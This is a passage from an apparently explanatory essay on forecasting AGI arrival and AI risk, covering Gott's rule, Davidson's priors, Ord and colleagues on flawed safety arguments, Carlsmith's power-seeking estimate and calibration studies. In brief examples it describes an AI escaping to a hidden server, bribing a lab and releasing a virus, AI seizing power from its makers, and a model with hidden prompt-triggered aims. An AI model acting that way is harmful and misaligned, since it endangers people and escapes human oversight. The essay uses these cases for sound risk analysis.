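The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached almost the same numbers by another route in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), the paper behind his estimate of how long our species will last. Astronomers since Copernicus have learned not to assume that Earth occupies a special place, and Gott extends the idea to time. If nothing is special about the moment at which you observe something, you are equally likely to be at any point in its span. There is then a 50% chance that you are in the first half, and that it will last at least as long again. For a wait that has already lasted 70 years,

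P(AGI within t years) = t / (70 + t)

This gives 12.5% in ten years, 50% in 70 years and 93% in 1,000 years. Gott usually reports a 95% interval, from 1/39 of the time already elapsed to 39 times the time already elapsed. For AGI, the interval is from less than two years to 2,730 years.

In *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), the physicist Carlton Caves doubts Gott's rule. He accepts that if you choose things without regard to their age, about half will be in the first half of their lives. But once you know how old a particular thing is, he argues, you should use what you know about how long such things last. Gott's rule gives a 60-year-old a 50% chance of living to 120, though almost no one lives that long.

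In 1999 Caves listed 24 dogs owned by people in his university department. Six were over ten years old. For each of these six, he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two to one in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age. If Gott's rule were right for these dogs, Gott could have expected to win $3,000. Gott declined, and by 2008 all six dogs had died.

Gott tested the rule on the 313 world leaders who were in power on the day his paper appeared. The 95% intervals were right for 94.55% of them, with one case still to be decided. That is good calibration, but Gott chose the leaders without regard to how long they had been in office, and Caves agrees that the rule works for such groups. The rule can still be badly wrong about an individual leader, such as one known to be dying.

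Caves concludes that the rule suits only things with no identifiable timescale. AI has identifiable timescales, such as the few years for which spending on computing power can keep growing at its present rate. Forecasters disagree about what this limit implies for AGI, but it is a reason to expect the next ten years to differ from an average decade since 1956.

The starting date is also open to question. Davidson considers the year 2000, when computing power comparable to a brain's was roughly affordable, and 1650, when philosophers were starting to represent rational thought with symbols. Gott's rule gives AGI a 28% chance within ten years if the wait began in 2000, and 2.6% if it began in 1650. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to save themselves work, gives 0.14%. But ancient years should count for less because technology changed so slowly then. When Davidson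 weights years by technological progress, the whole period from 5000 BC to 1956 counts as only 139 modern years, which raises the chance to 4.6%.

A comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* applies the rule to the years people spend wondering when AGI will arrive, instead of to calendar years. Most people who have ever wondered about this are alive now, because their number has grown so fast. If it keeps growing exponentially until AGI arrives, half of all the years people spend wondering will fall within the last doubling. At 11% a year, Davidson's central figure for the growth of AI research, a doubling takes less than seven years. A random person who asks the question should therefore expect AGI in about seven years, whereas counting calendar years since 1956 gives 70. Gott's argument doesn't determine which count to use.

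### Spreading probability over powers of ten

Someone who doesn't know whether AGI will take ten years or ten thousand may prefer a logarithmic prior. A prior is the probability distribution a person holds before seeing the evidence in question. A logarithmic prior gives the same probability to each tenfold range of time, so AGI is as likely to arrive 1 to 10 years from now as 10 to 100, or 100 to 1,000.

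If the range runs from 1 to 10¹⁰⁰ years, it contains 100 powers of ten. The first century covers two of them, so it gets 2% of the probability. If the range stops at 10,000 years, the first century covers two of only four powers of ten, so it gets 50%.

| Upper limit, in years from now | Chance that AGI arrives in the first century |
|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 50% |
| 10⁶ | 33% |
| 10⁹ (Earth may no longer be habitable) | 22% |
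| 10¹⁴ (normal star formation has ended) | 14% |
| 10¹⁰⁰ (heat death) | 2% |

The answer depends on the upper limit, which can't be left out because equal shares for infinitely many powers of ten could not add up to 100%. Yudkowsky and Aaronson both acknowledged this in their 2009 conversation, and Aaronson said he was not literally spreading his credence evenly over all exponents. The lower limit also matters. With an upper limit of 10,000 years, starting the range at one day instead of one year raises the first century's share from 50% to 70%.

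The heat death of the universe is a poor upper limit, because it has nothing to do with how hard AGI is to build. Anyone who uses it has to believe that AGI is as likely to arrive between 10⁵⁷ and 10⁵⁸ years from now as between 10 and 100 years from now. It makes more sense to base the limit on how long people are likely to survive and do research. A limit of 10,000 years gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first century, and a limit of a billion years gives 22%.

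The table also counts years from today. Suppose someone in 1956 had spread their credence about when AGI would arrive logarithmically over the next 10,000 years. By 2026 they would have to rule out the first 70 years and scale up the probability of the remaining years. They would then give AGI an 18% chance of arriving in the next century, with a median arrival about 770 years from now.

Yudkowsky told Aaronson that a logarithmic prior implies AGI should take roughly as long again as it has taken already, which is Gott's result. Caves shows that this doesn't follow from the prior alone. It also requires treating the present as a random moment in the wait, which Caves thinks is a mistake in the usual derivation. Ruling out the years that have passed gives Gott's rule by itself only if the prior gives each tenfold range of waiting times a tenth as much probability as the range before it, and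 such a prior favours short waits from the start.

### What "never" requires

A constant hazard, Laplace's rule and Gott's rule all make AGI certain to arrive eventually. To see when a model leaves room for "never", let the hazard h(t) change over time:

P(never) = exp(−∫₀^∞ h(t) dt)

The integral adds up the hazard over all future years. If the sum is infinite, the probability of "never" is zero, however small the hazard is in any one year. The next table compares three hazards that all start at 1/70 a year, the rate Gott's rule gives for 2026.

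| How the hazard changes | AGI within 100 years | AGI within 1,000 years | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1/70 | 76% | over 99.99% | 0% |
| Falls as 1/(70 + t), as in Gott's rule | 59% | 93% | 0% |
| Halves every 50 years | 54% | 64% | 36% |

The last two hazards imply similar forecasts for the next century, so even another hundred years of failure would do little to show which was right. Yet AGI is certain to arrive eventually under one, while the other implies a 36% chance that it never will. Anyone who believes AGI will never arrive therefore needs a reason beyond the record so far.

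One possible reason is that AGI, or a threat from it, is impossible. The hazard is then zero, so the probability of "never" is at least as high as the person's credence that such a threat is impossible. Landgrebe and Smith's argument about mathematics and minds would give such a reason if it succeeded.

Past failure can raise a person's credence that AGI is impossible, but how much depends on how soon they expected success. Laplace's rule gives zero probability to something never happening, and in 1932 the British scientist J. B. S. Haldane proposed an alternative that avoids this. Suppose someone in 1956 had split their credence equally between "AGI is impossible" and Laplace's starting assumption. Under Laplace's assumption, 70 failures in a row have only a 1 in 71 chance, but they are certain if AGI is impossible. The person's credence in impossibility would now be 71/72, or 98.6%.

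This apparently strong evidence against AGI comes from the unreasonable expectation that AGI would probably arrive in the first few years. Davidson tried more modest assumptions, starting with a 20% credence that AGI was impossible and a 1 in 300 chance that it would arrive in the first year if it was possible. The failures up to 2020 would then raise the 20% to only 23%. With a first-year chance of 1 in 10, they would raise it to 67%, which Davidson finds so implausible that he takes it as a reason to reject such a high first-year chance.

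"Never" also has a probability above zero if the hazard falls fast enough for its sum over all future years to stay finite. This could happen if researchers ran out of ideas or money and lost interest for good. In the last row of the table, however, the hazard a thousand years from now has to be about a millionth of today's. A single revival of interest in any later century would interrupt that decline.

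Finally, something else might happen first and end the process. Let a be the yearly chance of a threatening AGI and b the yearly chance of an event that rules one out forever. If both stay constant,

P(a threat ever happens) = a / (a + b)

Suppose that other dangers, such as plagues and asteroids, give humanity a one in a million chance of extinction each year, and that the yearly chance of a threatening AGI is one in 10,000. There is then a 99% chance that AI threatens humanity before one of these other dangers wipes it out. That chance would be below 1% only if extinction from other causes were more than 99 times as likely each year as a threat from AI, in which case something else would almost certainly wipe humanity out first.

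A ban on AGI could also end the process, but only if it lasts. A ban with a 1% chance of collapsing each year has about a 37% chance of surviving a century and a 0.004% chance of surviving a thousand years. For a ban to last forever, its yearly chance of collapse would have to fall over time.

The most hopeful possibility is that people make AI safe permanently. Suppose AGI is certain to arrive, the first one has a 10% chance of threatening humanity, and a safe one would help people prevent any dangerous successor. The chance that AI never threatens humanity is then 90%, so someone who expects AGI soon can still give "never" a high probability. This depends on the safety being permanent. If each later century had a 1% chance of a threat, the chance of avoiding one for 10,000 years after a safe start would be about 37%, and it would keep falling after that.

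### Davidson's forecast for 2036

Davidson's 2021 study tried to repair Laplace's rule by using what people know about other technologies. He asked what someone should have believed in 2021 if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and received only a yearly update on the number of AI researchers, the computing power they used, and whether AGI had arrived. By AGI he meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

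If the chance of success in the first year is 1/N, Davidson's preferred version of the rule gives the chance in the next year, after n failures, as

1 / (N + n)

Laplace's rule is the special case in which N is 2. A larger N means AGI looked harder from the beginning. It also means the person expected to wait longer, because the formula gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within the first N − 1 years.

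To choose N, Davidson compared AGI with several kinds of achievement. He listed 11 ambitious goals that fields of science and engineering had reached, with a median time of 75 years, and allowed for the bias from listing only successes. Inventions that transform work and society are rare, which suggested a yearly chance below 1/130. Notable mathematical conjectures have about a 1/170 chance of being solved each year. Davidson called all these arguments fairly weak and chose 1/300 as his central figure, with a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100.

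With N at 300, the 64 years without AGI up to 2020 lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then about 4%, compared with 20% under Laplace's rule. Davidson then questioned whether each calendar year should count as one trial. If progress depends on research or computing power, and both are growing unusually fast, a year of AI research should count for more than a year in a typical field. He tried counting each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers as a trial, and then each 1% increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system.

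| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more research | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| Davidson's overall estimate | 1% | 8% | 18% |

Davidson's central estimate is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. To reach it, he gave each of the three kinds of trial a starting weight of 30% and gave the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then shifted weight away from the versions that had given AGI by 2020 the highest probability. The same mixture gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2100. Davidson also calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, the chance by 2036 would fall to 4.6%.

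AI research had no clear-cut first trial, which led a reader of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, Epoch AI's guide to the model, to call the approach "useless". But the model can work without a clear-cut first trial. A first-year chance of 1/300 amounts to a median wait of 299 years, so a forecaster can instead ask how long a sensible person in 1956 would have expected AGI to take. People can argue about that question, though they cannot settle it by measurement.

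Davidson also tested the assumption that AGI could come from any single trial. In one alternative, researchers had to complete ten steps in order. When he gave both models the same chance of success over the first century, their yearly chances after 50 years differed by no more than a factor of about two, partly because the alternative leaves open how many steps remain, so only one might be left.

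The model is much less reliable over very long periods, because definitions of a trial that give modestly different probabilities for the next decade can give enormously different ones for the distant future. If trials are calendar years and N is 300, the chance that AGI takes more than 1.2 million years is only about 1 in 4,000. If trials are increases in total research, and the number of researchers stops growing in 2100, that chance is between 28% and 41%, depending on how fast the number grows before then. Once growth stops, each further 1% increase in total research takes longer than the last, so trials become very rare.

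### Two days before AGI arrives

Yudkowsky objected to these methods in 2009. He told Aaronson that if AGI took another 50 years, a person using this kind of reasoning would still expect to wait another 100 years two days before it arrived. Applied in 2026, Gott's rule gives about a 1 in 13,000 chance that AGI will arrive within two days, and it would give the same figure if a company had a finished system ready to switch on.

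The objection shows that the rule lacks sharpness, but not that it is badly calibrated. A person who knows only the date cannot tell the eve of AGI from any of the roughly 25,000 other days since 1956. Someone who had predicted "within two days" on each of those days would have been wrong every time. But a person who can look at the finished system has far better evidence than the date and would be foolish to keep using Gott's rule.

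Forecasters respond to evidence besides the time that has passed without AGI. Under Gott's rule, the median date for AGI moves two years later with every year that passes without it. But Sarma and colleagues report that the median date moved 13 years earlier between two large surveys of AI researchers a year apart. Ignoring what AI can do may also make the forecast probability too high. Davidson warned in 2021 that his model overstated the chance of AGI in the next few years, because the best systems of the time were plainly far from it.

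A prior of this kind is most useful as a starting point. Evidence that is three times as likely if AGI is coming within ten years as if it isn't would raise Gott's 12.5% to 30%. Davidson's formula with N at 300 gives only 2.6% for the ten years from 2026, and the same evidence would raise that to about 7.5%. If the evidence were a hundred times as likely, the two results would be 93% and 73%, so the choice of prior matters most when the evidence is weak.

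Such priors also show why researchers' long failure to build AGI doesn't mean it must be far away. Davidson found that the failures up to 2020 could not by themselves push the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5%. Anyone who gave a much lower figure must already have thought, before the research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years. To get a chance of one in a million for the next ten years, N has to be about ten million, which means that a sensible person in 1956 would have expected AGI to take about ten million years. There may be a good argument for that expectation, but it would have to rest on something other than the 70 years without AGI.

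## How much certainty an argument can support

An argument that AGI is impossible or would be harmless could justify a much lower probability of danger than 70 years of failed research can. How much lower depends on how likely the argument is to be wrong. People who are nearly certain that AI will kill everyone are also limited by the chance that their arguments are wrong.

### A million similar claims

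Suppose someone puts the chance that AI will threaten humanity this century at one in a million. If they are well calibrated, they could make a million claims with the same confidence and expect to be wrong about one of them. Making that many claims at one a day would take more than 2,700 years.

The other claims would have to be about as hard to judge as the one about AI, such as "nobody will learn to stop ageing by 2100" or "no fusion reactor will fit in a car this century". It is hard to believe that anyone could make a million forecasts like these and get only one wrong, especially since people who say they are 99% sure are usually wrong far more than 1% of the time.

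Some very low probabilities pass this test easily. If a lottery sells ten million tickets and draws one winner, a person can give each ticket a one in ten million chance of winning, and exactly one will win. The figure comes from a model of the draw, which the organisers can check by inspecting the machine and counting past results.

Nobody has a model of AI that is nearly as reliable. Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 ranged from 4% to 15% depending on what he counted as a trial. A threat from AI may be less like a cure for ageing than like a ghost that kills people, which nobody needs a model to dismiss, but showing this would require an argument about AI.

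Someone who thinks the total risk is very low must also assign a very low probability to every route to danger, including routes they have never considered. Suppose they put the total at one in a million, but also see a 2% chance that larger versions of today's models will become AGI this century and a 1% chance that such an AGI would threaten humanity. That route alone has a chance of one in 5,000, which is 200 times their total.

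### When the argument itself may be wrong

Toby Ord, who wrote about AI timelines much later, worked on this problem with two colleagues in *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008). They discussed the fear that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that would swallow Earth. Physicists had published arguments that this would not happen. They asked how much a person should worry, given that such arguments sometimes contain mistakes.

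Let X mean that the catastrophe happens, and let A mean that the argument against it is sound. The catastrophe can happen while the argument is sound, because even a sound argument may leave a small risk, or it can happen while the argument is unsound. These cases exclude each other and cover every possibility, so

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The chance that two things are both true is the chance of one multiplied by the chance of the other given the first. Applying this to each term gives

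P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

A safety study estimates only P(X | A), the probability of a disaster X if the study's argument A is sound. Suppose an argument puts the risk from AI at one in a billion. You are 99% sure that the argument is sound, and you would put the risk at 5% if it is not. The overall risk is then 10⁻⁹ × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about one in 2,000. Nearly all of that risk comes from the 1% chance that the argument is unsound, so it would still be about one in 2,000 if the argument had put the risk at zero.

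| Chance that the argument is unsound | Risk if it is unsound | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 1 in 200 |
| 1% | 5% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | about 1 in a million |

The last row is an example from Ord and colleagues. If you would put the risk at 5% were the argument unsound, you would have to be 99.998% sure that it is sound to get the overall risk below one in a million. This is a problem for anyone who relies on an impossibility proof, such as Landgrebe and Smith's argument about mathematics and minds. Even if the proof would rule out the risk when sound, someone who is only 90% sure of it still has to estimate the risk in the 10% of cases where it is unsound.

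P(X | not A) is the risk you would estimate from everything else you know if you learned that the argument had failed. It may be small, because an unsound argument can have a true conclusion. People who find AI risk absurd for several unrelated reasons can fairly put this probability well below 5%.

The probability an argument gives can differ enormously from the probability it is reasonable to believe. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the LHC. Suppose the chance of a flaw in his reasoning were one in a billion, and the chance of disaster given a flaw were also one in a billion. The overall risk would be 10⁻¹⁸, which is tiny but still 10²² times his figure.

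Ord and colleagues concluded that the LHC was riskier than officially estimated. It has since run for years without harming Earth, but that outcome was likely whether the risk was 10⁻⁴⁰ or one in 10,000.

### How often careful arguments fail

An argument about risk can fail because its background theory is wrong, because it applies a good theory to the wrong picture of the situation, or because somebody makes a mistake in the calculation. Ord and colleagues give examples of each. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin used Earth's heat to calculate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, less than a hundredth of its true age, because nobody yet knew about radioactivity. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese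 fisherman. In 1999, NASA lost a spacecraft bound for Mars because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

To estimate how common such mistakes are, Ord and colleagues looked at retractions. One study of biomedical research estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the best journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious errors is probably higher. Even hospital staff, who know that a mistake can kill, get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong.

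The chance of a mistake also grows with the number of steps in an argument. A safety study for an earlier American collider needed about 30 steps to show that the yearly risk of disaster was below two in a billion. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake was about 0.3%, more than a million times the study's upper limit on the yearly risk.

That study did contain a flaw. It relied partly on Earth having survived natural collisions between particles, but people could only ever observe a planet that had survived. The collider ran for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this. When they corrected the mistake, the estimated risk was even lower, at less than one in a trillion a year. A flaw in a safety argument is a reason to reassess the risk, which may turn out to be lower than first estimated.

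Arguments about AI are generally less secure than arguments about particle collisions, because they use vaguer concepts and nobody can repeat an experiment to check them. Guerzhoy, for example, challenged van Rooij and colleagues' proof about human-like AI the year it came out. Being 99.998% sure of that proof would have required believing that only one in 50,000 similarly scrutinized proofs on similar subjects has a serious flaw.

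When an argument puts a risk very low, allowing for mistakes in the argument should raise the estimate. Almost any other figure is higher than one in a billion, for example, so the possibility of a mistake pushes that estimate up. With a middling probability, allowing for mistakes adds uncertainty in both directions, so it shouldn't raise the estimate.

Additional arguments can reduce the problem if they do not all fail together. A later study of the LHC argued that black holes would evaporate, that any that did not would be unable to lose their electric charge, and that if they could lose it, old stars would already have shown the damage. Each argument covers cases in which the previous one fails. If five independent arguments against AI risk were each 90% likely to be sound, and any sound one ruled out the risk, the chance that all five failed would be one in 100,000. If the risk were 5%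 when all five failed, the total risk would be one in two million.

The arguments for near-certainty that AI is safe combine less well. Dettmers's argument about chips and the argument that current AI learns too slowly both assume that researchers won't find a much more efficient method, so a single discovery could defeat both. The argument that machines have no motive for taking power is more independent, because it could hold even if AGI arrived tomorrow, but the attack on Hugging Face weakened it.

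### The defence of very low probabilities

Many people suspect that worries about AI come from a refusal to give anything a probability near zero. *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*, an essay from the newsletter *From the New World*, argues against giving an unprecedented disaster at least a 1% or 5% chance just because smaller disasters have happened. It argues that probabilities in large systems often approach 0 or 1. For example, the chance that 20 fair coins all land heads is below one in a million, and for 40 coins it is below one in a trillion.

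Each detail added to a story about the future makes the story less likely, because it is another thing that has to be true. Yudkowsky's *Burdensome Details* describes an experiment in which 68% of subjects thought Ronald Reagan more likely to support unwed mothers and cut funding for local governments than to support unwed mothers at all. That cannot be right, because the first claim includes the second. Similarly, a vivid account of an AI that copies itself to a hidden server, bribes a laboratory and releases a virus may feel more convincing than "AI causes a catastrophe", although it is much less likely.

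Setting a minimum for every probability would also lead to contradictions. If every imagined end of the world had at least a 1% chance, anyone could invent 200 that exclude one another, with chances adding up to at least 200%. A minimum would also make people easy to exploit. In a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger threatens to harm trillions of people by magic unless you hand over your wallet. A minimum of even one in a million would make it seem worth handing over.

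These are good reasons to give specific stories very low probabilities, and to reject a fixed minimum. They don't show that the overall risk from AI is very low, because that risk is the sum of all the ways a catastrophe could happen, including those nobody has described. A reader of the essay made this point, listing a model trained towards the wrong goal, someone who deliberately builds a destructive system, and a model with hidden aims that an unlucky prompt triggers. The reader gave each a small chance and added them up, but wondered whether those chances came from good arguments or only from a reluctance to assign a probability of zero.

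The coin example also fails when the model might be wrong. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that somebody has supplied 20 coins with heads on both sides. The chance of 20 heads is then about one in 1,000, roughly a thousand times the chance with coins known to be fair. Calling a catastrophe as unlikely as 20 heads from fair coins requires knowing that the necessary events are independent and that nothing could cause all of them at once.

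*On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities* takes its real-world evidence from history. Earlier scientific and industrial revolutions all slowed down long before they produced anything like superintelligence. This is some evidence that the present one will too, but so few cases cannot support a tiny probability that it won't. Even if 20 such revolutions had all slowed down in time, Laplace's rule would give the next one a 1 in 22 chance, or about 4.5%, of not doing so.

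*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it needs to be to deserve attention. It dismisses Pascal's mugging as irrelevant to AI because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That reply needs support, since the mugger could also claim that his threat was 50% likely to be real. AI is different because people can describe how it might cause harm and look for evidence of each step. Ord and colleagues make a similar distinction when they consider whether their formula would forbid dropping a pencil. No plausible process connects a falling pencil with the end of the world, and *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two possibilities cancel out.

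### Applying the formula to confident doom

The possibility that an argument is mistaken lowers very high probabilities as well as raising very low ones. Suppose Yudkowsky and Soares's argument gives a 99% chance that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. Someone who is 80% sure that the argument is sound, and would put the risk at 20% if it isn't, should estimate the overall risk at about 83% (0.99 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

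If the risk of extinction is 30% when the argument fails, a person must be at least 86% sure the argument is sound to put the total risk of extinction at 90% or more, even assuming that a sound argument makes extinction certain. MIRI's version has five steps, so they would need to be about 97% sure of each one. That is a lot of confidence in claims about machines that do not yet exist, though far less than a person needs to justify an estimate of "one in a million". To put the total at 99%, they would need to be 98.6% sure of the whole argument.

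In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, Nuño Sempere of the forecasting group Samotsvety distinguishes the probability that a model produces from the probability a person should hold after considering everything, including the chance that the model is wrong. He suspects that many people use the first without adjusting it. He thinks a 70% or 80% chance of AI catastrophe within our lifetimes is probably too high, and puts the risk at around 10%.

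Sempere mainly doubts arguments about what happens in the limit. He accepts that an arbitrarily powerful machine would be very dangerous, and that AI which keeps improving will eventually become one. But this does not show that the danger will arrive as soon as AI passes human level, and milder versions of the problem may appear first. He also notes that a small, clever group has spent years constructing arguments for AI risk, while nobody has put the same effort into finding arguments against it. An argument that has faced little organised criticism deserves less trust, though it may still be true.

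### Multiplying the steps

An outcome that needs several things to happen can be unlikely even when each of them is likely. If six steps are all necessary and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all six is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. If each has a 50% chance, the chance of all six is about 1.6%.

The best-known calculation of this kind is in Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that by 2070 AI would take power from humanity against its makers' intentions. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as science or strategy, make plans, and understand what they could gain from power.

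| What has to happen by 2070 | Chance, given the steps above | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
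| The problem grows until almost all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This counts as an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's answer was about 5%, which he raised to more than 10% in May 2022. He never treated the figure as precise. When he tried low and high values for the steps, the result varied from about 1% to about 40%, and his own best guess moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. He also called the calculation a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen even if some steps in the table did not occur.

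Soares thought the figure was much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he gave the six steps probabilities of 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. More than half of the difference, measured as a ratio, comes from the two steps about how hard safe systems are to build and whether people could stop the damage from spreading. The table helps locate a disagreement like this even if neither set of numbers is right.

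Soares also criticised the method, arguing that people who try to sound reasonably uncertain will give each of n steps a chance of around 50%, so the answer will be close to 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the subject. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple stage fallacy. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an encyclopedia entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, gives his main example. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to become the Republican nominee for president. Silver gave him at most a 50% chance at each stage, and so about a 2% chance overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied at most a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 75%, and Trump won the nomination.

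Silver's low starting figure may have been reasonable, but he forgot that success at one stage is evidence about the next. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of passing each stage, or weak, with a 10% chance. Before the race, the chance of passing any particular stage is 50%. But the chance of passing all six is 0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶, or about 27%, which is 17 times the 1.6% you get by multiplying six halves. A candidate who passes four stages is almost certainly strong, and so has nearly a 90% chance of passing the fifth.

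The steps in Carlsmith's table could have a common cause of this kind. If governments and companies are careless enough to release systems that do a trillion dollars of damage, they may also be too careless to stop what follows. Carlsmith tried to allow for this by estimating each step's probability assuming the earlier steps had happened, but it is hard to imagine how much such events would change one's views. But Carlsmith also expected early failures to act as warnings, which would make the later steps less likely.

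Jeff Kaufman defends the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Yudkowsky had attacked his calculation of the odds that doctors could revive people frozen after death. Kaufman replied that he had made each probability depend on the earlier steps and had found no other plausible route to success. He added that businesses routinely predict sales by estimating how many customers will complete each step towards a purchase, and that this works better than guessing the total. That is good evidence for the method in business, where companies can measure each step with thousands of customers, but nobody can measure the steps to an AI catastrophe.

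Multiplying the probabilities of an argument's steps is mathematically valid. According to *Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, people get too low an answer when they treat optional steps as necessary or don't raise the probabilities of later steps enough to reflect the success of earlier ones. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* explains that people can also make an outcome seem too likely by listing many separate routes to it. If someone names ten independent routes to disaster and gives each a modest-sounding 10%, the chance of at least one is about 65%.

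The answer can therefore depend on whether an argument uses steps or routes. Soares illustrated this with invented figures, in a calculation where survival requires at least 20 years to prepare (50% likely), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research community (60%). Multiplying these gives only a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith answered that people might survive without all three, for instance if a mediocre research community solved an easy problem. The steps in Carlsmith's own argument are harder to do without, because AI cannot take power from humanity unless people build it and then fail to control it.

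Sempere thinks critics of Carlsmith's method move too quickly from "this could be biased" to "ignore the result". A low estimate may mean the method is biased, but it may also mean many things really do have to go wrong before AI could end humanity. For example, an AI that causes a great disaster would still have to do much more to kill everyone. Sempere divides his credence between the two explanations but leans towards the second.

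His proposal amounts to the formula from *Probing the Improbable*, with A meaning that Carlsmith's steps capture the risk. Someone who is 80% sure that they do, and would put the risk at 40% if they don't, should put the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 at 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 12%. Two-thirds of that comes from the possibility that the steps are misleading. That person would learn more by checking whether the steps share a common cause than by refining the six percentages.

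## How well people have predicted AI and the distant future

The percentages in Carlsmith's table are one person's judgements, and so is any figure for the chance that an argument is mistaken. Psychologists have tested such judgements for more than half a century by asking people many questions with known answers, recording how sure people are of each answer, and counting how often those answers are right. Checking forecasts that look a few decades ahead takes much longer, and few researchers have done it.

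### Answers people feel sure of

In *Knowing with Certainty* (1977), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people which of two causes of death was more common in the United States, and the odds that their answer was right. When people gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right only 73% of the time, rather than the 99% those odds imply. When they gave odds between 10,000 to 1 and a million to 1, they were right 85% to 90% of the time, which justifies odds of 9 to 1 at best.

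The participants may have misunderstood odds, so the psychologists lectured another group on how odds work. That group was still far too confident. In a further experiment, 39 of 42 people said they would bet on the answers to which they had given odds of at least 50 to 1, though those bets would have lost them money.

How overconfident people are depends on how hard the questions are. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) reviewed the early research in *Calibration of Probabilities* and compared 16 sets of results from their own experiments with two-choice questions. The share of correct answers ranged from 43% to 92%, but average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. People were less confident on harder questions, but their confidence fell much less than their accuracy, so they were very overconfident on the hardest sets and slightly underconfident on the easiest.

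Knowing a subject well didn't help people judge the limits of their knowledge. Graduate students in psychology answered 50 questions about psychology and 50 about other things. They got 76% right on each half, and they were no better calibrated on their own subject.

Questions about AGI are surely among the hard ones, so these experiments give some reason to distrust anyone who is nearly certain about it, whether they expect safety or disaster. The reason would be stronger if the questions in the experiments were typical. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn that a few deceptive questions can distort the results. If most people wrongly believe that potatoes come from Ireland and not Bolivia, a group that answers this question will look overconfident however sensible its members are. Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues developed a theory of when overconfidence and the effect of difficulty appear,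 disappear or reverse. According to the theory, people judge their accuracy quite well if researchers draw questions at random from a familiar subject instead of choosing misleading ones.

Ordinary people have also forecast real events well. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, 150 Israeli students estimated the chances of 15 possible outcomes, such as a meeting with Mao. They had no special knowledge of foreign affairs, but their 1,921 probabilities closely matched what happened. They did worse when they said something was certain or impossible. In a study of share prices, participants made 7,896 forecasts by dividing their probability among five possible ranges. They put all of it on one range in only 40 forecasts, and were right in 12 of those.

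### Ranges that are too narrow

A forecast of when AGI will arrive is usually a range of dates, and people are even worse at judging ranges than at judging single answers. In the best-known experiment, Alpert and Raiffa asked Harvard students who had already learned the basics of decision analysis to give a low and a high value for quantities they didn't know (*A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, 1969). They gave different groups different instructions.

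| What the students had to give | How often the truth should fall outside | How often it did |
|---|---|---|
| A range with a 98% chance of containing the truth | 2% | 46% |
| A range with a 99.8% chance | 0.2% | 40% |
| The lowest and highest possible values | never | 47% |
| "Astonishingly low" and "astonishingly high" values | rarely | 38% |

The groups missed about equally often, although some were supposed to be far more cautious than others. People seem to give much the same range whether asked for "very likely" or "certain".

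Alpert and Raiffa then told three more groups how badly they had done and urged them to widen their ranges. In two of the groups, misses fell from 39% to 23%. In the third they fell from 21% to 9%, still more than four times the 2% they were aiming for. The students' 50% ranges were also too narrow, with twice as many true values falling outside them as inside. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025) explains that this is hard to correct because someone who knows that people's ranges are too narrow may have widened theirs already, and could make them too wide by widening them again.

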